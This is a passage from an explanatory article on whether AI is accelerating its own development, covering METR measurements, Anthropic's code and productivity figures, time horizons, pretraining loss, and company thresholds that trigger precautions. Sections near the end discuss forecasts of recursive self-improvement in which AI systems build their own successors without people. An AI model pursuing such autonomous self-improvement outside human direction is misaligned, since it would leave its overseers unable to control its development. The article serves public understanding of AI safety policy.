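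METR also looked for obstacles and found no evidence that a shortage of algorithmic ideas, data or computing power would prevent further progress in the next twelve months. It was not confident in this finding, because its view of the obstacles had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

### Code, polls and projects that Claude led

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic's October 2026 securities filing reports that Claude's share was over 90 percent in September and that each engineer's daily code in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level.

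Anthropic called the factor of eight almost certainly an overstatement of the productivity gain, since it counts lines of code and not their value. The problem is clearer in the later figure, which shows code per engineer rising more than fivefold from one quarter to the next. Nobody has suggested that progress did too. Thomas Kwa of METR, in a personal analysis that some colleagues dispute, pointed out that if research needs other kinds of work in fixed proportion to code, there is a limit to how much faster coding can increase even the amount of code. If the other work initially took half of everyone's time, the amount of code could at most double. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that much of the new code is work people would not previously have thought worth doing.

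Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams in March 2026, and their median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. By October, users of its best internal model put the figure at about 12 times, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

In May 2026, METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample and Anthropic's framing of the questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called the evidence about Mythos's effect on research extremely limited.

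In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced programmers could use AI on some tasks but not others. The tasks where AI was allowed took 19 percent longer, although the programmers believed it had saved them time. METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, and thinks programmers probably do work faster with AI now. But it considers the new results very weak evidence of the size of the gain, because it had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who took part, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

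Even if the 12-fold figure were accurate, the company as a whole might move only about twice as fast. That would happen if AI made 55 percent of the work 12 times as fast and didn't speed up the rest.

A better measure is how much research Claude leads. Using ratings from its own models, Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. If Claude had done that 26 percent instantly and nothing else had changed, research would have gone about 1.35 times as fast. So if research did double in speed, most of the gain would have to come from AI helping with work that people lead. Anthropic's staff likewise told METR that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant.

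As far as anyone outside Anthropic knows, its researchers get this help from models with frozen weights, together with notes and files, rather than from models that learn on the job. The advocates of continual learning may still be right that models with frozen weights will fall short later.

### How long a task a model can finish

METR's best-known measurement is the *time horizon*. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, tests a model on the same tasks, and estimates the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. Anthropic cites horizons of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 20, 2026) estimates that the horizon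 doubles about every 3.6 months and that the best public models reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

Anthropic describes the trend as accelerating, from a doubling every seven months to one roughly every four. This acceleration doesn't appear in the three Claude models alone, whose horizon doubled about four and a half times in the first year and three times in the second. The individual estimates are also very noisy. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could do some of the hardest tasks in the set.

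Critics have objected to what the horizon measures. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, complained that a 50 percent success rate is a low standard, that the tasks are all software, and that part of the progress comes from tools attached to the models. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, noted that computers score every task, which favours tasks with a clear right answer, and that few tasks penalise mistakes. METR acknowledges these limits.

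In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam used data that OpenAI and Google had released on how often their staff's AI agents finish real tasks of different lengths. He estimated that the agents succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests. Extrapolations from benchmarks had implied tasks more than 30 times as long. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasters had predicted.

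Part of this gap was predictable, because METR times skilled programmers, and an expert who already knows the code can be up to ten times as fast. That difference is far too small to explain the whole gap, and Naam's point about messy work is a strong one. But AI with a short time horizon can still help a great deal when its work is easy to check. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people find promising directions because they "can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". If each attempt works one time in five, ten independent attempts have about an 89 percent chance of producing at least one success, though someone still has to recognise it.

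### Pretraining loss

According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, OpenAI shared how its pretraining perplexity had improved over time, asked other companies to do the same, and proposed using the measure to pace development. *Pretraining* is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Perplexity* is calculated from the model's *loss*, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. A model with a perplexity of 2 is on average as unsure of the next token as someone choosing between two equally likely options.

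OpenAI published the figures, which come from tests on its own code, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on November 22, 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. For example, if every tenfold increase in computing power cut the loss by a tenth, a loss of 1 would fall to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.729, with each drop smaller than the last.

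Pretraining loss is a more direct measure of the learning algorithm than lines of code, because it falls when a company finds a better way to turn data and computing power into knowledge. But the record shows only how fast the loss fell, not whether people or AI found the improvements, and the fall may be less steep on other kinds of text. OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. Since it was describing a future possibility, the record is better evidence that the rate of improvement can change quickly than that AI caused the change.

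### Drawing lines on a slope

Companies have promised to take precautions once AI speeds up its own development enough, so they need to say how much is enough.

| Line | Condition | What the company promised |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI makes two years of progress happen in one | Much stronger protection against theft, and monitoring of its own AI development |
| OpenAI, High | Like giving every researcher a good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Stronger security controls |
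| OpenAI, Critical | Full automation of AI research, or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) compares the High level with each researcher's 2024 baseline. It defines the Critical level as "fully automated AI R&D", shown by either a "superhuman research-scientist agent" or a model improvement as large as the one from o1 to o3, two of OpenAI's reasoning models, in about four weeks, a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024. A company could meet one of these criteria without the other, since only the second measures the speed of progress.

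Anthropic's threshold of a twofold speedup shows how awkward a cut-off can be to apply. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. It later published a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the measurement was too imprecise to determine whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's rule also applies if the company expects such a speed-up. On November 10, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A forecast is a sensible trigger for precautions that take months to put in place. But the declaration is therefore not a new observation, and it doesn't add to the evidence in METR's report.

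*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the Critical level comes too late, that nobody outside the company checks it, and that OpenAI hasn't defined a generational improvement. If "several months" means six, OpenAI would have made two and a half years of progress at the 2024 pace before meeting the second test. The article proposes stopping when METR's 50 percent time horizon reaches two months of working time, about 330 hours. At the doubling time METR reported in November, public models would get there from 27 hours in roughly thirteen months. An outsider could check that rule, but it would need much more precise measurements, because the interval for Opus 4.6 alone runs from 5 to 66 hours, about the same ratio as 27 to 330.

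These thresholds don't support the single-step view. A company can pick a factor of two because it has to pick some number, just as a country can set the voting age at 18 without believing that people's minds change on that birthday.

### A continuum, a tool or a turning point

Google DeepMind's 2026 report *From AGI to ASI* treats recursive improvement as a continuum and distinguishes three kinds: AI can improve the code and designs of AI systems, as AlphaEvolve does; it can improve the data they learn from; and many agents can cooperate to achieve more than one could alone. On this view, a company could be far along with code but have hardly started on the others, so whether recursive self-improvement has begun is a matter of degree, much like whether a country has industrialised.

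Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, goes further in treating the process as ordinary. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025, he described AI as an extension of computing. He said programmers had been speeding themselves up from the start, with compilers, code editors and search engines, and he placed language models on the same continuum. This view fits the evidence that Claude helps mainly as an assistant, but it explains less well why one company's pace would double in a year, unless the cause was mostly something else.

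*When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports both views among people who follow the subject. Some expect full automation of AI research and a rapid acceleration, while others see "a mundane extension of existing software tools". The report came out of a July 2025 workshop, before the speed-up that METR measured, and the division has persisted since. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR's finding about training compute does not rule this out, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

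Other people expect a sharp change once humans are no longer involved. In the most extreme of Anthropic's three futures, AI systems build their own successors and available computing power determines the pace. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, said he had been seriously wrong and that METR's report made superintelligence within one to two years seem much more likely. Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, puts the chance that AI companies build it within the next year at about one in three.

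These forecasts go well beyond what METR measured. They rely on the human share of the work shrinking, which could make the last stages of automation matter far more than the early ones. Anthropic has already seen the opposite effect, as code review has become a bottleneck because people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

The sceptics' best argument is that improving parts of a process under human direction does not make the process run by itself. A faster matrix routine, a better data filter and a thousand bug fixes all help, but people decide which to look for and what to do with the results. Nobody knows whether Claude would improve its successor at all if Anthropic's researchers stopped work. McCandlish, summarising METR, says AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

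This shows that today's process is not autonomous, which almost nobody disputes, but a loop that includes people can still be recursive. METR's report doesn't establish whether that loop is above or below the threshold for runaway growth, and a doubling could occur in either case.

### Choosing what to try next

Anthropic says its employees still have an advantage over AI in *research taste*, the judgement about which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. This is probably the best current candidate for a missing step in AI research. One of the three futures Anthropic describes, which it considers unlikely, is a stall in which more computing power and data cannot produce the judgement of a great researcher, and getting past it takes a new idea comparable to the transformer.

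Claude is already very good when somebody else sets the goal. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the starting code left a lot of room for improvement, so a real training run would speed up far less.

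Claude has also run a project, designing every experiment, on whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. A team of Claude agents closed 97 percent in 800 combined hours, at a cost of about $18,000. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

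Anthropic then tested judgement more directly, using 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken a detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's choice was better. The best model available in November 2025 won 51 percent of the time, and the best available in April 2026 won 64 percent. But Anthropic had chosen these moments because the researcher had gone wrong. On 127 moments when the researcher's move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time.

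A fairer comparison came in October 2026 from *TasteVal*, a test by Jaffe and Sherburn with eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments, so a model could not score well just by being a better programmer. Jaffe and Sherburn compared each model with the best attempt on each task from a group of 24 experts. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts. The best model's efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, which implies that the best model in December was only about a quarter as efficient as the best human attempts.

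Eight tasks is a small sample, and people chose all of them. Still, this is the company-era result that bears most directly on the single-step view. The share of code that Claude writes could rise to 100 percent whether or not a vital ingredient was missing, and the pace could double while one was still missing. TasteVal measured the supposed ingredient itself. Jaffe and Sherburn found that it rose from below the level of the best experts to above it in less than a year, through steady doublings and without a new kind of system.

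A proponent of the single-step view could answer that real taste means choosing the problem, which a person had already done in each of these tests. Anthropic accepts that it is unclear whether today's training methods can produce that ability. But it notes that research rarely advances through flashes of insight, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It guesses that AI models will learn taste as they learned to explain why a joke is funny, which they failed at for a time.
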